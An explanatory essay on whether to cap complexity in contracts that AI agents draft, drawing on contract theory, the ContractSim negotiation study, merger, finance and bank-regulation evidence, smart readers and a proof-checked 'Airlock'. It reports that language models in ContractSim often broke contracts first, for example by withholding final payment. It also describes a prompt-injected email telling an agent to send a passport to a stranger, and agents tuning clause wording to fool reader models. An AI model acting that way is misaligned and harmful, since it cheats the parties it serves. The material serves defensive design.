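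The argument about proof is compatible with *Contractibility Design*, where the cost of proof alone never makes a contract coarse. That model assumes the hospital can always get perfect evidence if it pays enough, but in reality some evidence can't be bought. If a contract sets one price for soup made from fresh carrots and another for soup made from frozen ones, and nobody can tell them apart after cooking, the distinction is useless even if an agent wrote it for almost nothing.

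Rinehart also suspects that American courts would throw out a contract that two AI agents drafted, because every state bars non-lawyers from drafting legal documents for other people. These bans might slow things down, but legislators could remove them.

Foresight is harder to obtain. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole 2008) argues that thinking through contingencies and their implications takes effort, so the parties rely on rules of thumb and leave gaps. AI probably reduces that effort, but it doesn't eliminate it or make the thinking reliable. An agent that has learned from past contracts will readily list strikes and floods as contingencies when prompted, but may miss an event that no past contract mentions.

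*Bounded Rationality and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2007), an earlier version of the paper, adds that contracts can also be too complete. For example, each agent might spend hours searching for unlikely events in which the other side would be at its mercy. One side's gain from a clause covering such an event is the other's loss, and both spend time searching, which a cap would spare them.

Corrao and colleagues don't model a person who must approve the text, but the manager's reading time has the main feature of a front-end cost, because she must read every distinction before the hospital signs, including those that never matter. By their reasoning, a contract that a person has to understand should stay coarse even if drafting costs nothing. This argument is much weaker if the manager lets software read the contract for her.

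### Paying a fixed share

The formula gives an estimate for one contract. Other researchers study how bad a simple contract can be in the worst case. Much of their work concerns payment for effort that the payer can't observe. Here the payer, whom economists call the "principal", is the hospital, and the worker, or "agent", is the caterer. A *linear* contract pays the caterer a fixed share of the value of the result.

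*Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) gives an example that fits the hospital. Ordinary cooking produces a result worth £1 a meal and costs the caterer nothing extra. Careful cooking produces a result worth £3 and costs £1.33. The best contract pays £1.33 for the £3 result and nothing for the £1 result, which leaves the hospital with £1.67. A linear contract must give the caterer at least two-thirds of the result's value to make careful cooking worthwhile. The hospital then pays £2 and keeps £1, which is no better than paying nothing and accepting ordinary cooking.

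The simple contract cuts the hospital's profit by 40%. But if the hospital pays the two-thirds share, the caterer still cooks carefully, and their combined gain is still £1.67. The caterer now gets 67p of that instead of nothing, so in this case the hospital's whole loss goes to the caterer.

The loss can be much larger in the worst cases. If the caterer can choose among *n* levels of effort, the best contract can earn the hospital up to *n* times as much as the best linear one. If there are at least three possible results and no limit on the number of effort levels, this ratio can be arbitrarily large, but only if the results and the costs of effort also vary hugely. Dütting and colleagues think few common versions of the problem have all these features.

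The bound also holds when the hospital's profit is compared with the most that the two sides could gain together. With *n* levels of effort, the hospital's profit from the best linear contract is at least 1/*n* of that amount, so with two levels, as in the cooking example, it is at least half.

The best unrestricted contract can also be strange. In another of their examples, the results are worth between 1 and 5.2, and the best contract pays about 3.93 for a result of 5, about 2.04 for 5.1 and nothing for 5.2. A caterer with that contract would spoil a few meals to bring the result down to 5. The calculation assumes the caterer can't do this, so the complex contract would produce less value in practice than calculated.

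Suppose the hospital knows what each level of effort costs the caterer and the average result that effort produces, but not how results vary around the average. Dütting and colleagues prove that a linear contract then gives the hospital the highest guaranteed profit, meaning its profit under the least favourable pattern of results that fits the averages.

For example, suppose careful cooking earns an average monthly score of 70 out of 100 from patients. A contract that pays a £1,000 bonus for any month with a score of at least 80 would cost the hospital nothing if every score is exactly 70. It could cost as much as £875 a month on average if the score is 80 in seven months out of eight and zero in the other. A contract that pays £10 a point costs £700 a month on average, however the scores vary. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Zuo, 2026) extends the result to several tasks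 at once, such as cooking and punctuality, where the hospital knows only the average result for each.

This is a cautious way to choose. A hospital with ten years of patient scores knows a good deal about how they vary, and would give up money by planning for the worst possible pattern. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) gives a less pessimistic argument. It assumes that the payer doesn't know the worker's cost of effort but knows how likely each cost is. Linear contracts then come close to the best possible profit if there is enough uncertainty.

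The simple contract can do badly when the uncertainty doesn't affect the deal. For example, if a caterer's cost could be anything from 1 to 100 but only caterers with costs very near 1 would ever make an effort, the hospital effectively knows the cost of any caterer worth paying.

### Limiting the number of options

Sellers can also add complexity by offering more options. A limit on options differs from a limit on conditions, because a customer who picks one option from a long menu may sign a short contract. But both limits raise the question of how much a few items can achieve.

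*Agent-Designed Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Celli, 2024) studies a provider that offers customers a menu and whose work the customers can't observe. It proves that the best menu of *k* options earns the provider at least *k* ÷ min(*n*, *ℓ*) of the profit from the best unlimited menu, where *n* is the number of types of customer and *ℓ* is the number of actions the provider can take. For example, if a caterer serves 12 types of hospital and can offer six standards of service, three options earn at least half the best profit. With 100 types and 100 standards, three options may earn only 3%, as with the 100 equal clauses. The guarantee can't be improved, because in some cases the best short menu earns no more than the guaranteed share.

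One practical advantage of a short menu is that it is easier to compute. Bernasconi and colleagues show that a fast method exists for menus with a fixed, small number of options, but that, as far as computer scientists know, no fast method can reliably find even a roughly optimal menu when the number of options is unlimited.

In *Complex Menus in Discriminatory Pricing* (2026), Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia study a single seller whose products vary in at least two ways, such as speed and storage. For almost any mix of buyers (in a technical sense), the most profitable menu is infinitely long if extra options cost nothing. If each option has a cost, the best menu is finite but grows without limit as that cost falls. Lahr, Niemeyer and Pycia expect AI to lower that cost for both sellers and buyers. They point to Amazon's cloud computing service, which offered one type of rented machine in 2006 and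 now lists more than 1,300 in a single region.

Their theorem concerns the length of the best menu. It doesn't show how much profit a seller loses by stopping at ten options, and the loss could be very small. It also deals with profit rather than joint value, and one of their examples shows how far the two can differ. In a catering version, 70% of hospitals value lunch at 80p and an evening snack at 20p, and the other 30% value each at £1. The seller can sell only the pair, for £1, or add lunch alone at 80p and raise the price of the pair to £1.80. The table shows the results per hospital, before any cost of offering the extra option.

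| | One option | Two options |
|---|---|---|
| Seller's revenue | £1.00 | £1.10 |
| Buyers' gain | £0.30 | £0.06 |
| Total | £1.30 | £1.16 |

The longer menu earns the seller 10p more and costs the buyers 24p. Total value falls because 70% of hospitals no longer get the evening snack, which costs nothing to supply in this model. Lahr and colleagues conclude that regulators might sometimes do well to restrict menus, for example by charging a fee for each option, even if long menus were free to write and read. In this example, any fee above 10p per hospital for the extra option would make the seller return to a single option. Lahr and colleagues don't recommend a general limit, because in other markets a longer menu brings in buyers whom the seller would otherwise exclude.

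### Pricing the cap for one contract

One party's profit is a poor guide to the total, so the hospital should ask the caterer's agent which prices, with and without the extra conditions, would leave the caterer equally happy. In the shortage example, the answer was £9.20 without the release clause and £8 with it. The caterer's profit is the same at both prices, so the hospital's loss of 80p is the joint loss. The agent has a reason to exaggerate, and a quote from a second caterer would help to check the answer.

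Suppose the hospital does this for its actual contract and finds that cutting the 30 conditions to ten would lose 2p a meal, or £2,160 a year. The cut would also save the manager 980 minutes of reading, worth £980 on the earlier assumptions. So far the longer contract is better by £1,180.

But she might also make a mistake that leaves the hospital paying £16,200 for 3,000 uneaten meals in a month with high food prices and few patients. If 20 more conditions raise her chance of missing a problem that large by more than about seven percentage points, the hospital is better off with the cap. Nobody seems to have measured that chance for supply contracts, but seven points is not much when more than a quarter of homeowners misjudged their insurance cover even in the cases where reading the policy helped.

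A regulator setting one cap for every hospital and caterer should do the last step differently, because the caterer receives most of what the hospital loses by such a mistake. The £16,200 is therefore largely a transfer between them. The regulator could still count it because people should not lose money through terms they could not follow, but that is an argument about fairness, not about the size of the joint gain.

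## What intricate terms have been worth in practice

All the figures in the hospital's estimate were invented, and nobody seems to have valued the conditions of a real supply contract one by one. The nearest evidence comes from simulated catering contracts between AI agents, military and merger contracts, investment products sold to households, and bank safety rules. On the whole, detailed terms seem to add value when both sides can work out what they are worth, and to cost money when only one side can.

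### Catering contracts between AI agents

ContractSim, a test by Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, is the closest match to the hospital's situation. Three recent language models (Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol) played a customer and a caterer in all nine pairings. Each pairing negotiated three times in each of six settings, and 159 of the 162 negotiations ended in agreement. The settings differed in how unpredictable the caterer's supplies were, how highly the customer valued the meals and how much money the caterer had at the start.

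A contract lasts 11 weeks, with six payments and five deliveries in alternate weeks. The customer has $200 and needs at least one pizza, one pasta dish and one soup in every delivery. The caterer buys mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. In the unpredictable settings, ingredient prices vary, part of an order may not arrive, and leftovers can spoil. Only the caterer knows the odds, and neither side can renegotiate after signing.

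A rough calculation for one of the two most unpredictable settings shows why a conditional term might help. The three required meals are worth $21 to the customer, and the ingredients for them, two units of each, cost $12 on average. But an order for two units is equally likely to bring one or two, so a caterer with no stock gets everything it needs only one time in eight. Doubling the order guarantees enough ingredients but raises their average cost to $24, more than the meals are worth. A "rollover" clause lets the caterer make up a missing meal in the next delivery, so it can order less without breaking the contract.

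Sajja and colleagues calculated the best possible contracts with and without such clauses, counting only contracts the caterer could keep at least 95% of the time. Besides rollover, the clauses let the customer deduct missing meals from the next payment, let the caterer substitute one dish for another, and let either side stop if the other broke the contract. The clauses added nothing when supplies were certain, but could give the two sides more when supplies were uncertain. The researchers chart the gap without giving a figure, so it can't be converted into pence per meal for the hospital.

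The models got none of this gain because they wrote no such clauses unless prompted. About 15% of the contracts they agreed to left at least one side worse off than if there had been no deal. In the setting with the $21 meals, only three of the nine pairings reached contracts that benefited both sides on average.

The researchers then told the models to beware of the other side defaulting and to consider adding contingency clauses. The caterer's chance of being able to keep the contract had averaged 90%, and the clauses the models added did little to raise it. They also did little to raise "completeness", which here means roughly the share of the contract's life that passes without a breach, not the share of possible events that the contract covers.

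Adding a clause can even do harm. The researchers took 30 of their own contracts and added every combination of rollover, deduction and substitution clauses to each, making 240 versions. In 18 of these, a deduction clause, alone or with substitution, left one side worse off than with no deal. The researchers had kept prices and quantities fixed, although a clause that shifts risk to the caterer normally needs a higher price. An agent that adds a clause late in a negotiation without recalculating the price could cause the same harm.

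One of the researchers' contracts, for $180 of food, uses about 200 words to set out the three clauses, and the clauses interact. The caterer can substitute soup for pizza, but not for a pizza it owes from last time. If the customer deducts the price of a missing meal, the caterer still owes the meal if the contract has a rollover clause, but not otherwise.

### What this means for a cap

On this evidence, a cap on conditions would sacrifice almost no value with today's agents, since they write few conditions and gain little from the ones they are told to write. Sajja and colleagues also tested a simple program that starts with an ambitious offer and gradually makes concessions. It never uses conditional terms, yet it tended to reach better contracts than the models, especially when supplies were unpredictable. The comparison favors the program, because the charts show its best results from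 many runs but the models' averages over three. Still, a hospital using such models would probably gain more from better quantities and payments than from extra conditions.

A cap would give up more of the gain with better agents, at least when supplies are uncertain. But the whole calculated gain came from four kinds of clause, so a limit of four conditions on the monthly bill might have allowed all of it. The researchers' software recognised only those four kinds, so the test can't show what a fifth would add. The ban on renegotiation also makes clauses look more valuable than they would be for a hospital that can renegotiate with its caterer by phone.

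The calculated gains also depend on both sides keeping their promises. In a separate test, the models carried out contracts written by the researchers, with partners that kept their side for as long as the models did. Depending on the model and its role, the models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment once all the food had arrived. Adding clauses to make a contract easier to keep did not help. An instruction not to break the contract, or a reminder that the two sides would deal with each other again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The simulation had no courts, so real parties would have more reason to keep their contracts, but a clause is still worth less if the hospital has to sue to enforce it.

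### Jet engines and busy officials

Human negotiators seem to choose the amount of detail more sensibly. Crocker and Reynolds (1993), in *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, studied how the US Air Force bought aircraft engines. They assume that a more complete contract gives each side less room to take advantage of the other later but takes more work to design. A firm fixed price is the most complete way to price an engine contract, while looser contracts leave some or all of the final price to be settled later.

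In a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised, Reynolds (1989) had already examined how the tightness of these contracts depended on the time until the work was due, uncertainty about the technology, and the manufacturer's reputation. In the published study, Crocker and Reynolds found looser contracts for newer technology and more distant deliveries, where a firm price is hardest to set, and tighter ones with a manufacturer that had a history of disputes. They conclude that the parties chose the degree of completeness that kept the total cost of doing business low.

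This is good evidence that detail was worth something to the Air Force, which chose more of it where it gave the most protection. But the study infers that value from the parties' choices rather than measuring it in dollars. Both sides also had specialists who dealt with each other year after year, unlike the hospital's manager.

*Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, another article in the RAND Journal of Economics, comes closer to measuring what detailed terms are worth. It covers 150,000 US government contracts from 85 procurement offices over 11 years. Staff retirements, which had little to do with what an office was buying, suddenly made some offices busier, so the change in workload works a bit like an experiment. Busier offices used fewer firm fixed prices and less competitive bidding, faced a higher risk of renegotiation, and paid more. Some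 of the extra cost may come from weaker competition rather than looser contracts, but the result still suggests that skipping the work of writing a contract can be expensive. AI agents could do much of that work, but the manager would still have limited time to review the contract.

### Why merger agreements grew

A merger agreement covers the months between agreeing on a takeover and completing it. Coates (2016), in *Why Have M&A Contracts Grown?*, collected 564 of them from 1994 to 2014. To keep the deals similar, he included only cash takeovers worth at least $100 million in which an American buyer acquired an American listed company outside heavily regulated industries. The average contract grew from 16,994 words to 44,730, and its Flesch-Kincaid grade rose from about 20 to about 30. The contracts' average Reading Ease score is about 3, far below every American insurance minimum.

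Coates tested three explanations. Lawyers might pad contracts to impress clients who can't judge their work, which he calls grandstanding. They might be reacting to new laws, lawsuits and financial risks. Or they might have found better ways to get a deal done. He compared 50 contracts from 1994–97 with 50 from 2011–14, section by section, to tell these explanations apart.

| Section | Share of early contracts | Share of late contracts |
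|---|---|---|
| The target states that it has proper controls over its financial reporting | 0% | 83% |
| The target states that it has paid no bribes | 3% | 38% |
| The parties will cooperate if shareholders sue | 21% | 75% |
| Disputes go to a named court | 21% | Over 98% |
| The buyer pays a fee if it fails to complete, for example for lack of finance | 8% | 42% |
| The buyer can withdraw if it cannot raise the money | 67% | 0% |

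Most of these changes have an obvious cause. The statement about controls appeared after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed accounting scandals such as Enron's. The statement about bribes spread as American prosecutors brought more bribery cases against companies involved in mergers. The last two rows are related because buyers gave up the right to withdraw and sellers accepted a fee instead.

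Sections that were new or had become much more common made up about 21% of the words in the late contracts, or roughly a third of the growth. Coates treats this as a minimum, since it leaves out some other new clauses and the definitions that go with them. The rest of the growth could be useful detail or padding. He thinks the early contracts were often flawed because they left out useful terms that were easy to add, such as a named court.

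Coates's best example of a useful invention is the "top-up option". A buyer can offer to buy shares directly from the target's shareholders, and if it ends up with 90% of the shares, it can complete the merger without a shareholder vote. If it gets only 80 of 100 shares, a top-up option lets it buy 100 new ones from the target, which gives it 180 out of 200, or 90%. The clause appeared in 1999 and was in 80% of such offers by 2009–14. Deals with a top-up option took 56 days on average, and all closed. Similar offers without one took 71 days, and 94% closed. Coates notes that the clause may have been more common in deals that would have gone smoothly anyway, although the difference remains after he controls for factors such as deal size and price.

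The law professors Robert Anderson and Jeffrey Manns are much more critical. They compared about 12,000 merger agreements with the most similar earlier ones and found that, on average, lawyers had rewritten more than half the text although the terms were alike, which they call "editorial churning". Coates replies that their method seems to count a changed comma as an edit, and that they overlook the growth in length and so mistake new clauses for pointless rewording. He is a former merger lawyer, so he has useful experience but also a reason to think well of the profession. Both sides could be partly right, since his own count doesn't explain most of the growth.

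Even a useful clause may benefit only one side. In *Are Merger Clauses Value Relevant to Bidder and Target Shareholders?*, Palia, Coates and Wu compared the clauses in a large sample of American deals with share price movements when the deals were announced. Bidders' shareholders earned higher returns when the agreement had clauses that protect the bidder. This suggests that the details matter to investors, but not that the two companies combined gain from them.

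### Complex products sold to households

The clearest evidence of harm comes from retail structured products, which are investments that banks sell to ordinary savers and whose return depends on a formula, such as the growth of a share index up to some limit. Claire Célérier and Boris Vallée (2017), in *Catering to Investors Through Security Design*, analysed the formulas of 55,000 products sold in 17 European countries between 2002 and 2010. They measured complexity mainly by counting the features in each formula, such as a cap on gains or a condition that triggers early repayment.

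One example is a product from La Banque Postale, a French bank, linked to 18 shares. Each year, the bank recorded the average gain of the three best-performing shares and then removed them from the list. At the end, savers got their money back plus 70% of the average of those yearly figures. The formula is less generous than "the three best shares" sounds, because each year's choice excludes the earlier winners. Most savers couldn't value this formula, while a bank can do it with standard software.

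Célérier and Vallée found that products with more complex formulas advertised a higher "headline rate", the return a saver would get in the best case, and tended to be riskier. For a smaller group of products, the researchers estimated what each was worth on the day of sale, and found that the bank's markup was higher when the headline rate was higher and the formula more complex. The gap between headline rates and ordinary interest rates also widened as interest rates fell, which is when a high headline rate would tempt savers most.

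The study shows only a correlation, and savers might knowingly pay more for features they want. Some complex products have also helped savers. *Can Security Design Foster Household Risk-Taking?* (Laurent Calvet, Célérier and colleagues, 2023) examines Swedish products from 2002 to 2007 that guaranteed savers most or all of their money back. Households that bought them, especially cautious ones, invested more in shares as a result and could expect higher returns overall, even after the bank's markup. But the guarantee was easy for those buyers to understand. The headline rate is also easy to understand, but it describes only the best case.

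The hospital's caterer could use the same trick. Its agent might offer £4.60 a meal instead of £5.00, but only in months when food is cheap and the hospital orders at least 9,000 meals and pays within seven days. If these conditions were all met in one month out of 12, the discount would save the hospital £3,600 a year. If the agent raised the price in the other months by 5p, the hospital would pay at least £4,950 more in those months.

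Professional buyers, like households, can accept complex terms without being compensated for the added risk. Andra Ghent, Walter Torous and Rossen Valkanov (2019), in *Complexity in Structured Finance*, studied bonds backed by American mortgages from the years before the 2008 financial crisis. Bonds from more complex deals defaulted more often and earned less, yet their buyers, mostly institutions, had not been offered higher interest to make up for it. So an organisation can't assume that having a purchasing department protects it.

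### Simple and complex measures of bank failure

A detailed rule can also fail because nobody has enough data to get the details right. Andrew Haldane and Vasileios Madouros (2012), then at the Bank of England, made this argument in a speech called *The Dog and the Frisbee*. A dog catches a frisbee by running so that the angle at which it sees the frisbee stays roughly constant, without solving equations about wind and spin. They thought bank regulation had instead become more complex. The first international agreement on bank capital, signed in Basel in 1988, was 30 pages long, the second 347 and the third 616.

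Regulators can measure a bank's safety in two main ways:

leverage ratio = capital ÷ total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital ÷ sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

Suppose a bank has £100 billion of assets and £3 billion of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. Its leverage ratio is 3%. If the risk weights of its assets average 30%, it has £30 billion of risk-weighted assets and a risk-weighted ratio of 10%, which looks much safer. Banks could often calculate the weights with their own models, which might contain thousands of estimated numbers.

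Haldane and Madouros looked at about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, just before the financial crisis. The simple ratio helped predict which banks would fail, but the risk-weighted one did not to any significant degree. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2014), in *Taking Uncertainty Seriously*, found a similar result for 116 large banks.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international rules, set out the main objection to a simple leverage ratio in *The Regulatory Framework* (2013). If a bank needs the same capital for every asset, it has a reason to swap safe assets for risky ones that pay more. The evidence from 2006 can't settle this, because most countries did not limit the leverage ratio then. Banks were trying to make their risk-weighted ratios look good, and this alone could have made those ratios a worse guide. If regulators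 had relied only on the leverage ratio, banks would probably have learned to make it look good too.

*The More the Merrier?* (Buckmann and colleagues, 2021) tested combinations of measures on banks' figures from 2005 and 2006. A leverage ratio, a risk-weighted ratio and a measure of stable funding together identified a high share of the banks that later failed, with fewer false alarms than any one alone. The current international rules also combine a risk-weighted requirement with a minimum leverage ratio. For a complexity cap, this suggests that a few different terms that check each other may work better than one term or hundreds.

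The hospital has the same lack of data when its agent estimates what a clause is worth. Suppose a type of food shortage has a one in five chance of happening each year. There is an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) that it won't appear in the last ten years of records, and the agent might then conclude that a clause about it is worthless. If the agent estimates the value of 30 clauses this way and keeps those that look best, it will tend to pick ones it has overvalued, so the real loss from a cap is smaller than the agent estimates.

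### Detail that both sides can price

These different results seem to depend on whether both sides can value the terms, not on the contract's length. Merger agreements are far longer and harder to read than the terms of a structured product, but some of their extra detail is clearly useful. Both merging companies have specialist lawyers and bankers who can tell them what a clause is worth and ask for something in return. With a structured product, the bank writes the formula and only the bank can value it. The worst-case theorems on simple contracts don't capture this difference, because they assume that the side receiving the contract understands it.

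The comparison is only suggestive, because mergers and savings products differ in many other ways. A better test would give two groups of buyers the same clauses but only one group the means to value them. Nobody seems to have run such a test for contracts between AI agents.

Even if both sides' AI agents use the same model, the caterer's agent has information the hospital's agent lacks, including what the food costs, how much of it spoils and which suppliers are unreliable. A better model wouldn't give the hospital's agent that information, so the hospital should check each clause separately. Before the manager sees the contract, the hospital's agent should estimate what each conditional term will cost or save the hospital over the year, using only information the caterer doesn't control.

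The minimum payment passes this test. The hospital has its own patient numbers, and in any month when it orders 6,000 meals instead of 9,000, it pays £15,000, at £5 a meal, for food that nobody eats. A clause that raises the price with "the Caterer's average ingredient cost" fails, because that cost is in the caterer's own accounts. The agents could replace it with a public food price index, which the hospital can look up and which would protect the caterer nearly as well.

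A cap might, for example, allow up to four conditions on the monthly bill, provided the hospital's side can price each one. That would give the caterer's agent a reason to share information, because a clause it wants would count as priceable only if the hospital could check the figures.

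## Letting AI explain or bound terms a person cannot read

A cap on conditions excludes terms that both sides might have valued correctly and wanted to keep. Instead, the hospital could let the agents write whatever they like and give the manager software that reads the contract for her. In *Contracts in the Age of Smart Readers*, a 2022 law review article, Arbel and Becher call such software a "smart reader". Or the hospital could leave the 40 pages as they are and add a single page that overrides them and limits how badly the agreement can turn out.

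### The case for smart readers

Arbel and Becher argue that language models can simplify legal wording, adapt an explanation to the reader, interpret terms, and rank a contract against others. The manager could use all four, especially ranking, because she has no other catering contract to compare with this one. To rank it, however, the software would need access to other hospitals' contracts, which are often confidential.

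Under the other rules, somebody has to guess in advance what the approver needs to know. With a smart reader, she can ask her own question, such as what the hospital will owe in February if it closes two wards and food is expensive. The software can search the contract and all 12 referenced documents for the answer. Reading them herself would take more than seven hours at two minutes a page. On the earlier invented figures, cutting the 30 conditions to ten would lose £2,160 a year and save £980 of her time. A good smart reader might save most of that time without cutting any conditions.

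Using AI to read terms could also improve what the other side offers. According to a Jotwell review of the article, companies may offer one-sided contracts because people don't read them. In the example based on Rasmusen's model, the manager refused a clause that might have gained the hospital £50, because reading it would have cost £60 of her time. If software cuts that cost to £5, reading is worthwhile whenever the clause has more than a one in ten chance of being good for her. The caterer's agent then gains little by writing a misleading clause.

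### How accurate the explanations are

Arbel and Becher tested how well language models from about 2023 could simplify contracts. According to the abstract in Public Citizen's *Arbel & Becher paper on the pluses and minuses*, the models shortened contracts by 49% and lowered their reading level from college to fifth grade without losing too much essential information. But they sometimes got legal terms wrong and occasionally gave misleading or false information. Arbel and Becher concluded that the models could not replace a lawyer but could help with everyday transactions where nobody would hire one.

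Models have improved a great deal since then, so the test is a poor guide to their current error rate. The chance of at least one mistake also rises with the number of terms in a contract. If a model explains each term correctly 98% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that it gets at least one of 30 terms wrong is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance is about 3%.

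More recently, in the homeowners insurance experiment, AI models corrected two law professors about the deck with hidden termites. Schwarcz and colleagues had run all the scenarios through several OpenAI models, including o3, then the company's most advanced "reasoning" model, and the models' answers matched theirs on every other scenario. The professors had relied on a line that covers collapse from insect damage the owner didn't know about. The models cited a later clause, which covers the deck only if the damage results directly from the collapse of a building or part of one. The policy treats a deck as separate from the building, and the deck's own beams had given way. The professors admitted that they had read the policy only partially, as they suspected many homeowners do.

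This is one catch in a short excerpt, so it doesn't show how often the models would succeed on 40 pages. Their agreement on the other scenarios is weak evidence of accuracy, since the models and the professors could have made the same mistake. Still, the example suggests that the manager should use a smart reader mainly to look for problems. A lawyer writing on the blog Property Insurance Coverage Law recommends asking several models for the strongest contrary interpretation, having them quote the exact wording that supports it, and checking that wording in the original. The manager can check an objection that quotes a clause in a minute or two, but she can't check an assurance that the contract is fine without reading the whole contract.

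In Needham (2026), *Logue on New Research Suggesting Many Homeowners Don’t Understand Their Insurance Policy*, Kyle Logue, one of the professors behind the research, says that AI has helped consumers in some settings and backfired in others, and that nobody has tested it on insurance. He says his team is designing a second study with the same scenarios and questions as the first, in which some participants can ask a language model anything they like. The team will record their questions and the model's answers. AI could backfire if people ask questions that are too narrow. A homeowner who asks whether the policy covers earthquakes might correctly be told no, and still not learn that it covers a fire caused by an earthquake.

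### Trusting a second machine

The manager is now partly trusting a second system instead of understanding the contract. People already sign documents that they understand only through a lawyer's explanation, but a lawyer owes the client duties and usually carries insurance. According to a machine-made summary of the smart-readers article, which Arbel (2022) posted on his website, people have little recourse against the makers of software that misreads a contract. The hospital should therefore make a named person or company answerable for the explanation. With the software switched off, the manager should also still answer the questions about what the hospital would owe in a bad month, to show that she has learned something from it.

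The smart reader may also make the same errors as the drafter. Suppose the hospital's agent overlooks a harmful combination of clauses in 10% of contracts. If the smart reader misses 10% of those and its errors are unrelated to the agent's, 1% of contracts will reach the manager with an unnoticed problem. If it runs on the same model and repeats half of the agent's oversights, at least 5% will. The hospital should use a model from a different company as the smart reader, and should not use the agent that negotiated the deal, which has a reason to present it favourably. It should also instruct the smart reader to find faults, not to assess whether the deal is good overall.

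The caterer could try to fool the software too. Arbel and Becher warn that sophisticated parties can exploit the models, whose workings users cannot inspect. The caterer's agent could, for example, test different wordings of a clause on popular models until they all described it as harmless. Requiring exact quotations limits the damage only when the software raises an objection.

Another problem is that the agents have little reason to stop at 40 pages if software can read 400 as easily. Longer contracts give the software more chances to make mistakes. At 98% accuracy per condition, it would almost certainly get at least one condition wrong in a contract with 300. The people who order meals on the wards would also depend on the software every day. A limit of four conditions on the monthly bill is therefore still useful, because it lets the manager check the software's explanation against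 a short table.

Arbel and Becher also worry that judges and policymakers might become less vigilant too early. A court might reason that the manager had no excuse for missing a clause because a machine could have explained it, which would be unfair if the machine had explained it wrongly.

### One page that overrides the rest

A limit on outcomes can protect people who understand very little of a contract. Since 2015, British rules have stopped payday lenders from charging a borrower more in interest and fees than the amount of the loan. Someone who borrows £200 may still get a bad deal, but they know they will never owe more than £400 in total, whatever the contract says about late payment.

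The hospital's agent could insist on a page like this, with the rest of the contract left as intricate as the agents please:

- The hospital pays at most £50,000 in any month, plus £5.50 for each meal it orders above 9,000.
- The contract ends after 12 months and does not renew unless the manager signs again.
- The hospital can leave at the end of any month, without a fee, if it gives notice by the first day of that month.
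- The caterer may not stop deliveries without 90 days' notice, share patients' data, or pass the cooking to another company without the manager's consent.
- This page overrides every other term, document and program, including any that claims priority over it.

The right to leave protects the hospital more than the monthly limit does. With only the limit and the fixed term, the manager could commit the hospital to 12 × £50,000 = £600,000. With the right to leave, if she discovers a bad term just after the notice deadline, the hospital pays for the rest of that month and the next, which is at most £100,000, assuming it orders no extra meals.

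The caterer would want a higher price per meal in return for accepting the limits. If food prices would otherwise take the bill to £59,000 in one month out of ten, the limit costs the caterer £9,000 in that month, or £900 a month on average, so it would want about 10p more for each of the 9,000 meals. This extra charge is like an insurance premium. Most of it is not a loss to the two sides together, because the hospital pays less in the worst months. The joint loss could be larger if the caterer is small and would go bankrupt in a bad month, or if it needs a long contract to justify buying equipment.

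Agents could get around the page by moving charges to places it doesn't cover. For example, a delivery company owned by the caterer could bill the hospital separately. The page should therefore include everything the hospital pays to anyone for supplying the meals.

### What the manager still does not know

The page shows the manager the worst the deal can be, but she still needs the key-facts document, which shows an ordinary month and the worst one, to judge whether the price is reasonable. She expects to pay about £540,000 a year. The caterer's agent could write terms that bring the bill to exactly £50,000 every month, and the hospital would then pay £60,000 a year more than she expects without any limit being breached.

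She also doesn't know which of the 30 conditions will affect her staff. One might require the wards to send in their orders by noon or lose the right to change them. That would not break any rule on the page, but it could annoy the nurses every day for a month before the hospital could leave.

Some harms, such as patients becoming ill from the food, can't be limited by capping the hospital's payments. The hospital should not let the page limit what the caterer owes it, and even an unlimited promise of compensation is worth only what the caterer can pay. The list of banned outcomes also covers only what somebody thought of. Writing it takes some of the foresight that a complete contract requires, although it is easier to think of a few disasters than of every event that might cause them.

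The right to leave is also less useful if no other caterer can take over quickly. If the nearest alternative needs three months to start, the manager can give notice, but patients will still need meals in the meantime. A hospital that relies on this right should know before it signs who would take over.

### Proving that the limits hold

The hospital could sue over a payment that breaks the limit, but by then the money would have gone. Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, propose software that blocks such a payment before it happens. It works like this:

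1. The parties write their clauses in a formal language, which is precise enough for a program to check.
2. The AI agent that carries out the contract runs inside an isolated system called the Airlock. The Airlock holds the money and documents that the contract covers, and the agent can act on them only through it.
3. Before each action, the agent supplies a mathematical proof that the clauses will still hold afterwards and while the action is under way.
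4. A small program checks the proof. If it is valid, the Airlock carries out the action. If not, nothing happens, and the agent gets an error message and can try something else.

Write *s* for the situation before the action, D(*s*, *s*′) for "the action could lead from *s* to *s*′", and C(*s*′) for "the clauses hold in *s*′". The agent then has to prove that

for every *s*′, D(*s*, *s*′) implies C(*s*′).

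It has to prove this for every starting situation that fits what it can see, because some facts may be hidden from it. It also has to show that the action has at least one possible result. Otherwise, a description that left out every result would make the statement true by default.

Suppose the hospital has paid £45,000 this month and the agent wants to pay another £4,800, with a bank fee of up to £300. The total could reach £50,100, so the statement that it can't exceed the monthly limit is false and has no valid proof. A payment of £4,600 would bring the total to at most £49,900, and the proof is simple arithmetic. The agent doesn't need a separate limit for each payment, and it can change its plans as long as every step keeps the total within the monthly limit.

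The untrusted agent has to find the proof, which may be hard, while checking it is easy. In an example from Ciliberto and colleagues, a family hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa on a budget of €2,000. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency commission, and the Airlock blocks the booking because the hotel has no qualifying rating. Then an email tells the agent to send the family's passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock blocks that too, because the contract allows only the consulate to receive it. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the bad motive or the trick, since neither action has a valid proof.

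### What the proof covers

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold at every moment from the start of the contract to its end, even if the agent is malicious. This depends on four assumptions:

- The program that checks proofs never accepts a false one.
- The description of each action covers everything that the action can actually lead to.
- The Airlock starts the contract only when the clauses hold, and keeps them true between the agent's actions.
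- The Airlock runs as designed.

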